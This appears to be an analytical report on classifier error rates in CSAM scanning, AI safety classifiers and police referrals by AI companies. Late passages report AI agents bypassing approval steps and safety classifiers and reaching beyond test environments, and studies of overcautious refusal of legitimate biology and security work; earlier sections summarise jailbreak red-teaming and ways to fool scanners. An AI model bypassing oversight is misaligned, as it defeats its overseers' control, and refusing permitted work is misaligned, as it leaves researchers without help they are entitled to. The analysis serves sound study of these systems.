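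Surveys can reach people whom the police have missed. *Identifying the Demographic and Internet Use Characteristics of Technology-Facilitated Child Sex Offenders* (Salter, Whitten and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2022 survey of about 4,900 men in Australia, Britain and the United States. Between 7% and 11% admitted to at least one online sexual offence against a child, under a broad definition that included flirting online with someone under 18. Those who admitted an offence used privacy tools more than the other men did. However, these tools included WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which many people use for innocent reasons, so the difference doesn't show how many of the offenders were trying to avoid a scanner.

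Some offenders certainly hide their activity. *Characteristics and Behaviors of Anonymous Users of Dark Web Platforms* describes suspects on a hidden forum who took various precautions and cautioned one another. Eight of them said they had produced abuse material themselves, and about a third of the sample had regular access to children. If people like these are overrepresented among those determined to evade detection, then losing half the true flags removes more than half the benefit.

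### The theory of strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his features before Jury classifies him, but he makes a change only if acceptance is worth more to him than the money or effort it takes. Jury wants its classification to be correct for his original features.

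"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families who really own at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 more. The school can then require 140. Only families that started with at least 100 will find it worthwhile to reach that number, so the school selects the same pupils as if nobody had cheated.

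The main result generalises this trick. When costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do with the books, a fast algorithm can use examples to learn a classifier that does almost as well as possible against people who adapt. The best possible classifier may still make many errors. Hardt and colleagues proved that for arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. In their tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the approach beat a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little and the researchers had estimated the spammers' costs badly.

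The theory is less encouraging for scanning. In the school example, deserving families adapt too, by buying 40 useless books. Innocent senders of photographs don't know they have anything to adapt to, so a company that makes its classifier stricter to catch evaders will also flag more innocent senders. Suppose the company lowers its threshold and recovers half of the 11,700 lost true flags, but the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. It then has 17,550 true flags and 28.8 million false ones, and precision falls again, to 0.06%.

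The model scores Jury on overall accuracy, which is a poor measure when violations are this rare, so a designer would first have to weight the errors by their costs. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) notes that researchers typically assume everyone faces the same known cost of adapting. That cost differs between careless and determined offenders. An offender can also leave for another service, which Contestant can't do in the model.

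Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence against evasion, because details of a classifier leak and outsiders can often learn how it works from its decisions. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance. This is a reason not to publish the classifier itself, but a weak reason to withhold its error rates, because an offender could learn very little from them about how to avoid detection.

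### Error rates that go out of date

A test before deployment measures how a classifier performs on material from people who are not yet reacting to it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the general problem, in which using a classifier changes the data it later has to classify. The usual response is to retrain the classifier repeatedly on newer data. For CSAM, though, the newer data consist largely of what the company or the police have caught, so retraining can make the classifier better at finding careless offenders without helping much with careful ones.

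A classifier's sensitivity can decline without the published figures showing a problem. If adaptation reduces sensitivity by 2% of its current value each month, 90% in January becomes 71% a year later. The false positive rate doesn't change, because innocent people are still sending the same kinds of pictures. The company would see fewer flags, but it would also see fewer if there were less abuse material to find.

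The material also changes for reasons unrelated to evasion. The IWF, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. NCMEC counted over 182,000 reports in 2025 of offenders possessing, making or trying to make such material. Hash matching can't find a newly generated picture, and a classifier's results on older photographs don't show how well it recognises generated ones.

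Compulsory scanning could make existing error rates even less reliable. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*, the scientists who signed the September 2025 letter expected evasion tactics to change quickly if scanning became mandatory. If they are right, the sensitivity measured under today's voluntary scanning would overstate the share of violations caught under a law that gave every offender in Europe a reason to adapt. A regulator could require regular retesting, but testers would still have difficulty finding the violations that the classifier misses.

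### Manufactured flags and planted material

People can also attack a scanner by causing false matches. The scientists' 2023 letter warned that someone could make harmless pictures that match listed fingerprints and use them to frame innocent users or flood the police with false reports. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied that people can also set off fire alarms, and that society responds with legal penalties rather than abolishing fire departments. It added that making a false match without access to the list takes far more work than pulling an alarm. Neither the letter nor the reply cites a case involving a real user.

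Manufactured flags make extra work for reviewers and do the most damage to systems that are otherwise accurate. Ten thousand of them would barely increase the imaginary classifier's 9.6 million flags, but adding them to Google's 1,834 hash matches would cut precision from 99.5% to 15%. At a minute each, one reviewer would need about a month to clear them, and real cases would wait in the same queue. A reviewer who looks at the pictures should reject the manufactured flags. If the company forwards matches without looking, the police receive them, and checking them at an hour each would occupy five or six investigators for a year.

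Planting real abuse material on someone is more dangerous for the accused, because the reviewer will correctly confirm what the picture shows. Like a hijacked account, it puts genuine CSAM under an innocent person's name, but here the attacker wants that person to be blamed. Requiring several flags doesn't help, since someone who can plant one picture can usually plant thirty. Apple's figure of less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year covered only accidents. If attackers framed one account in a billion each year, framing would be at least a thousand times as common as those accidents.

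Some people would want to do this. *Testimony of Michelle DeLaune* (DeLaune, 2025), given to the US Senate by the head of NCMEC, quotes members of a violent online group threatening to "swat" a child's home, which means making a hoax emergency call so that armed police go to the address. Swatting is a closer comparison than the fire alarm because the caller picks a victim. Legal penalties also deter attackers less when the evidence points to the victim.

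As with hacked accounts, the company's records can help, especially if each report includes how the file reached the account. Companies can also treat receiving a file as much weaker evidence than sending one.

### The fall in reports from messaging services

The clearest recent change in the number of detections looks like evasion at first sight. The European Commission gives these figures for NCMEC reports concerning the EU:

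| Type of service | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messaging and email | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| Social media and online gaming | 325,800 | 351,700 | 393,500 |

Reports from messaging services fell by 59% in 2024. DeLaune calculated that companies reported about seven million fewer incidents worldwide in 2024 than in 2023, even after she adjusted for bundled reports. Facebook accounted for about 6.9 million of that drop. She thought encryption was the most likely cause, since Facebook Messenger began encrypting messages by default in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also reported 20% fewer cases, which she could not explain.

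Offenders didn't have to do anything to produce this fall. Meta changed the default for everyone, so a careless user who had never heard of scanning disappeared from the statistics along with the determined ones. The effect on errors is different too:

| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything scanned, nobody evades | 23,400 | 9.6 million | 0.24% |
| Half of offenders evade | 11,700 | 9.6 million | 0.12% |
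| Half of all traffic is no longer scanned | 11,700 | 4.8 million | 0.24% |

The last row is based on the assumption that the unscanned half is typical of the whole. In that case, encryption reduces detections by as much as evasion does, but it also halves the number of innocent people who have a picture wrongly flagged. A company could distinguish encryption from evasion by checking whether its false flags had also fallen.

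Some offenders may have moved to encrypted services on purpose, but these totals can't show whether they did. The totals also don't show many offenders moving to social media. Reports from social media rose by 41,800, less than a tenth of the fall in messaging reports, and a new US duty to report online enticement probably contributed to the rise. DeLaune was right that fewer reports don't necessarily mean fewer crimes, but the drop in reports doesn't show that the number of crimes stayed the same either.

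Two interruptions to the EU's legal permission for scanning support the view that the number of reports depends on what companies scan. The first, from December 2020, led to the 58% drop that ECLAG cites, and NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* gives the same figure for reports concerning the EU. Before the second, in April 2026, Germany's federal police warned of a drastic drop. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds, and Meister reported in June that the police were still receiving over 500 reports a day, compared with an average of about 560 in 2024. The police said they could not yet link the slight decline to the change in the law, because the numbers often fluctuate.

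### Does extra effort deter offenders?

The 2023 letter predicted that offenders would respond to scanning by moving to other techniques and services. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection calls this fatalism. It argues that safeguards are supposed to add friction, that they never work perfectly, and that the people running them adapt as well.

Many offenders haven't adapted to hash matching. Companies have used it for well over a decade, yet people still send files that have circulated for years. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Hash matching is designed to find copies, so these figures overstate how much of all abuse material is old. Even so, they show that offenders could have avoided millions of detections that year with a little caution.

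There is less evidence that extra effort makes people stop. Salter and colleagues cite earlier research in which online offenders responded to police pressure by taking fewer and more carefully chosen opportunities to abuse children. That would mean less abuse, but the remaining abuse would be harder to detect. *Web-Based Health Services in Forensic Psychiatry* discusses a natural experiment from 2013, when Google and Bing began removing abuse material from their results and showing warnings for certain searches, while some other search engines did neither. Comparing the two groups can show whether searches fell where the warnings appeared, but some people who stopped searching there may have looked elsewhere.

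Deterrence and evasion both reduce the number of flags, so the count alone can't show which one occurred. If 11,700 true flags disappear, some of the people responsible may have hidden their pictures better and others may have stopped sending them. If a third of the missing flags are due to people who stopped, 3,900 fewer pictures would be sent each year, but the scanner's statistics would record that benefit as a loss.

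## Classifiers that block AI models' answers

Companies that run AI models also have to find a few dangerous exchanges in an enormous amount of traffic. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses is a student, a patient or a scientist, but a capable model could also help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but users sometimes get around that training with a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the model to answer. Some companies therefore add separate classifiers, which score the user's prompt and the model's answer and block the answer if the score is too high.

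A false positive usually means only that the user doesn't get an answer. Nobody looks at the user's family photographs, and the company doesn't report the user to the police unless it separately decides to. On Claude Fable, the most capable model that the AI company Anthropic offers to the general public, the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a flagged biology request goes to Claude Opus 5, which could not give an attacker as much help.

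The user also finds out immediately when a classifier blocks an answer. This makes false positives much easier to study than in message scanning, because anyone with an account can send harmless questions and count the refusals.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 to stop jailbreaks that draw out help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules for which content to allow and block. Developers use it to generate artificial conversations and train the classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, without seeing the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor, reports that the first version refused 0.38% of live traffic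 and added 23% to computing costs.

The new system uses an *exchange classifier*, which judges the prompt and the answer together. An answer can look harmless alone but dangerous next to the question, so a classifier that sees only the answer will miss the danger. The exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the whole conversation as the model writes its answer. Anthropic ran it on a larger model than the old answer classifier used, which raised the cost of screening by half.

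To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheaper classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the expensive one. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable at this first stage because it never refuses anything itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which reuses calculations the AI model has already made. As the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it produces thousands of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for one open model, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

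A probe that scores every token could easily stop an answer because of one stray word, so Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens in training. Each training conversation has a single label, even though a dangerous conversation may start harmlessly. Training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, which keeps it from learning to flag harmless openings.

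When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

Anthropic had people attack each version, using eight forbidden questions about weapons. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The results were:

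| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system undoubtedly uses less compute than the first, but whether it is more robust is less certain. Attackers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks of the first system in 695,000 attempts and one of the last system in 198,000. If the two were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and the questions between rounds.

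In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a *universal jailbreak* of the final system, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is encouraging, but we can't apply the rule of three as we would to innocent pictures, because attackers learn from their failures. Nobody in the bounty programme fully broke the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

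The table also shows that the new architecture does not account for most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, the paper's main claim about false positives. Anthropic's newer implementation of the original design already refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses more often than the two before it.

### Two tests in sequence

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers score exchanges without affecting what users see. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

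Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day, and one in a million is a real violation. Suppose also that the probe passes on 98% of the violations and the second stage flags 90% of those. All four figures are invented, but with Anthropic's two rates they give:

| | Violations | Innocent exchanges | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
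| Escalated by the probe | 980 | 55 million | 1 in 56,000 |
| Refused | 882 | 499,000 | 1 in 570 |

The two stages' sensitivities multiply, so the system catches 88% of violations. The second stage can't recover the 20 violations the probe failed to escalate, so the first threshold has to be low. The false positive rates also multiply, but only if we measure the second stage's rate, here 0.9%, on innocent exchanges that the probe has already escalated. The second stage's rate on ordinary conversations would be much lower.

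Anthropic's results show how far a cascade's refusal rate can exceed the rate predicted by assuming that its stages make independent errors. Anthropic set both its exchange classifier and the second stage of its cascade to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The cascade's first stage passed on only about a tenth of live traffic. If the two stages made independent errors, the cascade should have refused about a tenth as much as the exchange classifier alone, or 0.004%. It refused 0.036%, compared with 0.038% for the exchange classifier. The two systems used different underlying models, but the result suggests that the first stage passed on nearly every innocent exchange that the second stage would wrongly flag.

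A cascade of this kind mainly saves money. The cheap classifier cost a third as much per exchange as the expensive one, which examined a tenth of the traffic. The total was 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything, and the cheap classifier accounted for 77% of that total. Replacing the cheap classifier with an almost free probe, and escalating 5.5% of the traffic instead of 10%, reduced the total from 43% to 5.5%. This matches the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

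The probe seems to make different mistakes from the small classifier. On attempted jailbreaks, its scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than a second, even smaller classifier's did. When all the systems were set to refuse the same share of WildChat, combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining the two classifiers.

### What a refusal rate on live traffic measures

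At a billion exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500,000 daily refusals, and the first version's rate of 0.38% would mean 3.8 million. Nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes if real violations are as rare as in the example.

The refusal rate r includes correct refusals as well as false ones:

r = s·b + f·(1 − b)

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = b·(s − f), which cannot be larger than the base rate b. If one exchange in a million is a violation, the false positive rate is within 0.0001 percentage points of the refusal rate. Even if one in 10,000 were a violation, a refusal rate of 0.05% would imply a false positive rate of at least 0.04%. A company can therefore estimate its false positive rate closely from live traffic without reading the conversations. It can't estimate sensitivity this way, because violations hardly affect the refusal rate.

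This shortcut fails if the classifier's target is common. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, and biology questions are not rare. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar policy on cybersecurity. The classifiers block harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security holes, which could come from an attacker or a defender. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

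A developer and a user can disagree about whether a block is a false positive. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's request is not a false positive if the request falls into a deliberately blocked category, though she would reasonably call it a mistake.

The decision rule helps explain why Anthropic accepts so many needless refusals. With one violation per 570 refusals, refusing is worthwhile overall if missing a violation is more than about 570 times as bad as a needless refusal. Most people would agree that substantial help with a biological weapon is far more than 570 times as bad. But a miss does little harm if the user can get the same answer elsewhere.

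On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. It reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The classifier does so over 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. By Anthropic's account, the original failure to block the technique did the public little harm, but the company lost its best public model for more than two weeks as a result.

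### Errors among biologists and security researchers

Some users can face a much higher refusal rate than the 0.05% average, because a classifier for weapons biology makes most of its mistakes on other biology. Suppose innocent biology questions make up 0.5% of the billion daily exchanges but receive 80% of the 500,000 refusals. Then 400,000 of the 5 million innocent biology exchanges end in a refusal, a rate of 8%, or 160 times the average. The rate for all other exchanges is about 0.01%.

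The difference matters even more when an AI agent works on a long task, because one refusal can stop the task. At a refusal rate of 0.01% per step, a task with 20 steps has a 0.2% chance of at least one refusal. At 8%, the chance is 81% if the steps are independent. A fallback model can keep the work going, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers who connect through the programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves.

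Cunningham and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in their own tests, where the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A small anonymous test of Fable 5 gives a more extreme example. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the testers sent the model 120 exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
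|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. The test is undated but probably preceded a major update in August. It largely confirms that Anthropic was blocking biology, as it had said. The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects the testers chose. In the last row, none of the 45 questions was blocked, which is compatible with a true block rate of up to nearly 7%.

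In tests on professional work, AI systems from several companies had high refusal rates. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task. OpenAI's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%.

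Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so the likelihood ratio was below one. If a system refuses 40% of routine tasks and 20% of hazardous ones, a refused task is less likely to be dangerous than a task picked at random. But Wintermute and colleagues made this outcome likely by hiding the hazards in attached files, such as a protein sequence, and choosing routine tasks with alarming vocabulary. One routine task, for instance, was a request for molecules that would bind to cobra toxin, as an antivenom does. The results are good evidence that the filters react to wording, but not that they do worse than chance on ordinary traffic.

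*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controlled for wording better. It used 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions with different target proteins: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous germ, and one from the most tightly regulated germs and toxins. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same 141 prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Only a third of the prompts were harmless, so the model with the highest rate must have refused more than four-fifths of the harmless ones.

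Weidener and colleagues argue that a model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of its safety. They prefer Youden's J, here the refusal rate on the riskiest prompts minus the rate on the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusal rate. J is a fairer comparison, but it gives both rates equal weight whatever the base rate. A model that scores 0.787 could refuse up to 21% of harmless requests, which would be intolerable on live traffic. Some of the riskiest prompts are also legitimate research, so refusing them isn't always right.

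*BioTIER* (2026) reported more favourable results. Most of the 52 models it tested answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and models could refuse more of the high-risk questions without refusing more biology questions in general. The studies probably differ so much because the refusal rate depends on how closely the harmless questions resemble the dangerous ones.

Small tests also can't establish that classifiers rarely refuse experts' requests. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a screening program for genome-editing plans, which refused none of 288 legitimate plans. By the rule of three, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1%, twenty times Anthropic's average on live traffic. The 288 plans came from three templates, and if we count each template as one independent test, the upper limit rises to 63%.

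Security researchers have similar trouble. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts on average, counting answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. The rate was 34% for analysing malware and 44% for making systems harder to attack, but zero for reading logs. The refusals came from the models' own training, so the figures don't measure the newer separate classifiers.

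Students who mentioned that they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than the others (11.6%). They may have asked riskier questions, but removing the claim from refused prompts reduced the refusal rate on the same tasks to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. An attacker can make the same claim, so an unverified claim is weak evidence of innocence and may even count against the user.

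### Giving vetted organisations a less restricted model

Anthropic has responded partly by making its public classifiers more precise. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describe three updates:

| 2026 | Model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
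| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If these measurements are comparable, biology blocks have fallen by about 91% since the launch of Fable 5, and cybersecurity blocks by about 84% since shortly before Fable 5.1. But Anthropic gives only relative changes, so we can't work out how often a biologist's request is still blocked. Part of the fall in cybersecurity blocks comes from a policy change in Fable 5.1, which began to allow users to look for software vulnerabilities. Many requests that used to be blocked were then allowed, without the classifier becoming any better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1.

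The other response is to check the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

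Vetting changes both the base rate and the costs in the decision rule. This example uses invented figures:

| | General public | Vetted organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that are violations | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Cost of a needless refusal | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of a miss | 1 million | 1 million |
| Likelihood ratio needed to refuse | 1 | 1,000 |

For the public, the company should refuse anything that is even slightly more typical of attackers than of innocent users. Fable 5 treated biology roughly this way at its launch. For vetted organisations, the base rate is a hundred times lower and a refusal does more damage because it interrupts professional work, so the company should refuse only on evidence a thousand times as strong. One classifier could serve both groups with different thresholds.

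However, the harm from a miss may not stay the same. A vetted organisation's name and address are known, which should deter misuse and make it easier to investigate. But a skilled scientist with an unrestricted model could do far more damage than an amateur. If that made a miss 100 times as harmful, the likelihood ratio needed would fall from 1,000 to 10, and vetting would justify much less freedom.

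Vetting is also a classifier, and it can make errors. It may admit an impostor, or an honest laboratory whose account a hacker later takes over. Attackers have more reason than most people to seek the less restricted model, so the base rate of attackers among vetted users could be higher than it looks. Vetting may also exclude students, independent researchers and small laboratories that have legitimate uses but can't easily prove it. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some organisations in the United States.

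Moving experts to another model also affects the people who stay on Fable. If four-fifths of the innocent professional requests move to Mythos and no attackers do, the remaining requests of that kind on Fable are about five times as likely to be malicious. A larger share of the public classifier's flags will then be correct, even though the classifier hasn't changed. An honest researcher who hasn't gone through vetting will therefore look more suspicious than before.

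Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the gap between their test scores is a rough measure of how much the safeguards lower a user's results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. In November, the gap on a related test of scientific tasks was under one percentage point, with Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%. These scores are averages over many kinds of task, so someone who works on viruses all day would see a much larger drop.

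### Monitoring what AI agents do

Companies also use classifiers to watch for misconduct by AI agents, such as an agent that gets around a restriction to finish its task. Nobody knows the base rate of such misconduct, and each new model can change it overnight for every user. In its report on the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to reach resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task. But the newer model still sometimes bypassed approval steps and the classifiers that decide whether an agent may act without asking. Anthropic added that its automated audit gave it less insight into very long tasks and groups of agents working together. The incidents a company discovers therefore give only a minimum for the base rate, and the true rate could rise with a more capable model even if the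 previous one improved on its predecessor. This uncertainty makes alarms hard to interpret. If a monitor were as accurate as the imaginary classifier from the first section, about half of its alarms would be correct if one agent session in 1,000 involved misconduct, but less than 1% would be if one in 100,000 did. Reviewing a random sample of sessions, including ones that raised no alarm, would help a company estimate the base rate, but it would have to repeat the review for every new model.

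## Reporting dangerous users of AI systems

After a classifier blocks an answer, the AI company usually does nothing more. Some politicians and campaigners want companies to tell someone, usually the police, about users who seem likely to hurt themselves or others. The demand grew after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose conversations described gun violence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account without notifying anyone. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself.

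O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Staff had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required before it would go to the police. The company had since loosened the rule so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time, and it would now refer the same account to the police.

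OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) puts the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is very similar to the old wording, but it can cover a user who poses a risk without having a plan. Neither wording gives a probability, so outsiders can't tell how far the threshold moved.

The classifier correctly flagged the account, but OpenAI chose the wrong threshold for a referral. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision, because it would have flagged the same account and staff would have applied the same rule. The one detection failure was in OpenAI's system for spotting banned users, which missed a second account that Van Rootselaar had used. The company found that account only after her name became public. Nobody knows whether the police would have acted on a referral, or whether doing so would have prevented the shooting.

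### A billion users and a hundred attackers

A reporting policy could affect many people who aren't planning an attack. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI company has a billion users, and in a given year 100 of them plan a deadly attack and leave traces of it in their conversations. If a classifier flags 90% of those 100 and one in 10,000 of everyone else, it produces 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one flagged user in 1,100 is planning an attack.

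This classifier has a likelihood ratio of 9,000, ten times that of the imaginary classifier in the first section. Its precision is still lower, at 0.09%, because only one user in ten million is an attacker. The 100 attackers exclude those who never mention their plans to a chatbot, and no classifier of conversations can find them.

The company could afford to have people check every flag. At half an hour each, it would need about 28 full-time reviewers. Suppose they refer 72 of the 90 flagged attackers to the police. The precision of the referrals then depends on how many innocent people they refer as well:

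| Innocent flagged users referred | Innocent people referred | Attackers referred | Precision of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 72 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 72 | 42% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 72 | 88% |

### What reviewers can learn from a conversation

Reviewers should be able to dismiss most false flags quickly, because a whole conversation contains much more context than one message. For example, the conversation can show that a flagged message about school shootings is part of a student's essay. OpenAI describes several stages of review. Trained staff first read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

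The remaining cases are harder to judge than a doubtful photograph. A reviewer reading someone's violent fantasies has to predict what that person will do, and the person may not have decided yet.

Even clinicians who meet people face to face predict violence poorly. In a 1993 study by Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner, staff at a psychiatric emergency department judged which patients might become violent, and the researchers followed the patients for six months. Of the patients the staff worried about, 53% were violent, compared with 36% of similar patients they did not worry about. Most of a chatbot company's false flags would be easier to judge than these patients, but its reviewers would have only text to help them judge the hard ones.

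The police can find out things that the company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour. A referral can therefore be reasonable even if the company is far from sure that the user is dangerous. But the investigation that produces this evidence also harms innocent users.

### Over 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It did not disclose how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how many it had made in earlier quarters. We therefore can't tell whether the lower threshold increased the number of referrals, or how many were right.

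By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter. Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The company has not published a threshold for these referrals.

At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI would refer about 800 people a year. If all 90 of the flagged attackers in the example were among them, precision would be 11%. That measure is too harsh, because the referrals also cover other dangers. One of the two cases OpenAI cited as evidence of their value concerned cyberstalking in Florida.

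The other case shows why it is hard to judge whether a referral was correct. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, and a court order now keeps him away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

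The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put an innocent man in jail for nearly two months. Because the police intervened, nobody will know what he would otherwise have done. A successful referral can look like a false alarm, so the share of referred users who later attack someone would understate how often the company was right. The share charged or convicted is a better measure, although it depends on what local law treats as a crime.

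OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

### Judging a threshold by one miss

The public knows about the Tumbler Ridge killer's OpenAI account because of the killings, but not about other accounts that looked equally worrying to staff and whose owners hurt nobody. Without those accounts for comparison, it seems obvious that OpenAI should have called the police.

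Suppose OpenAI's staff had seen 20 such accounts that year, including Van Rootselaar's. Referring all of them would have sent the police to 19 harmless people. If there had been 2,000 accounts, it would have sent them to 1,999. Either way, the news would have been that the company had seen a killer's account and not reported it. Needless police visits rarely become news, so anyone who sets a threshold in response to the last disaster is likely to ignore them.

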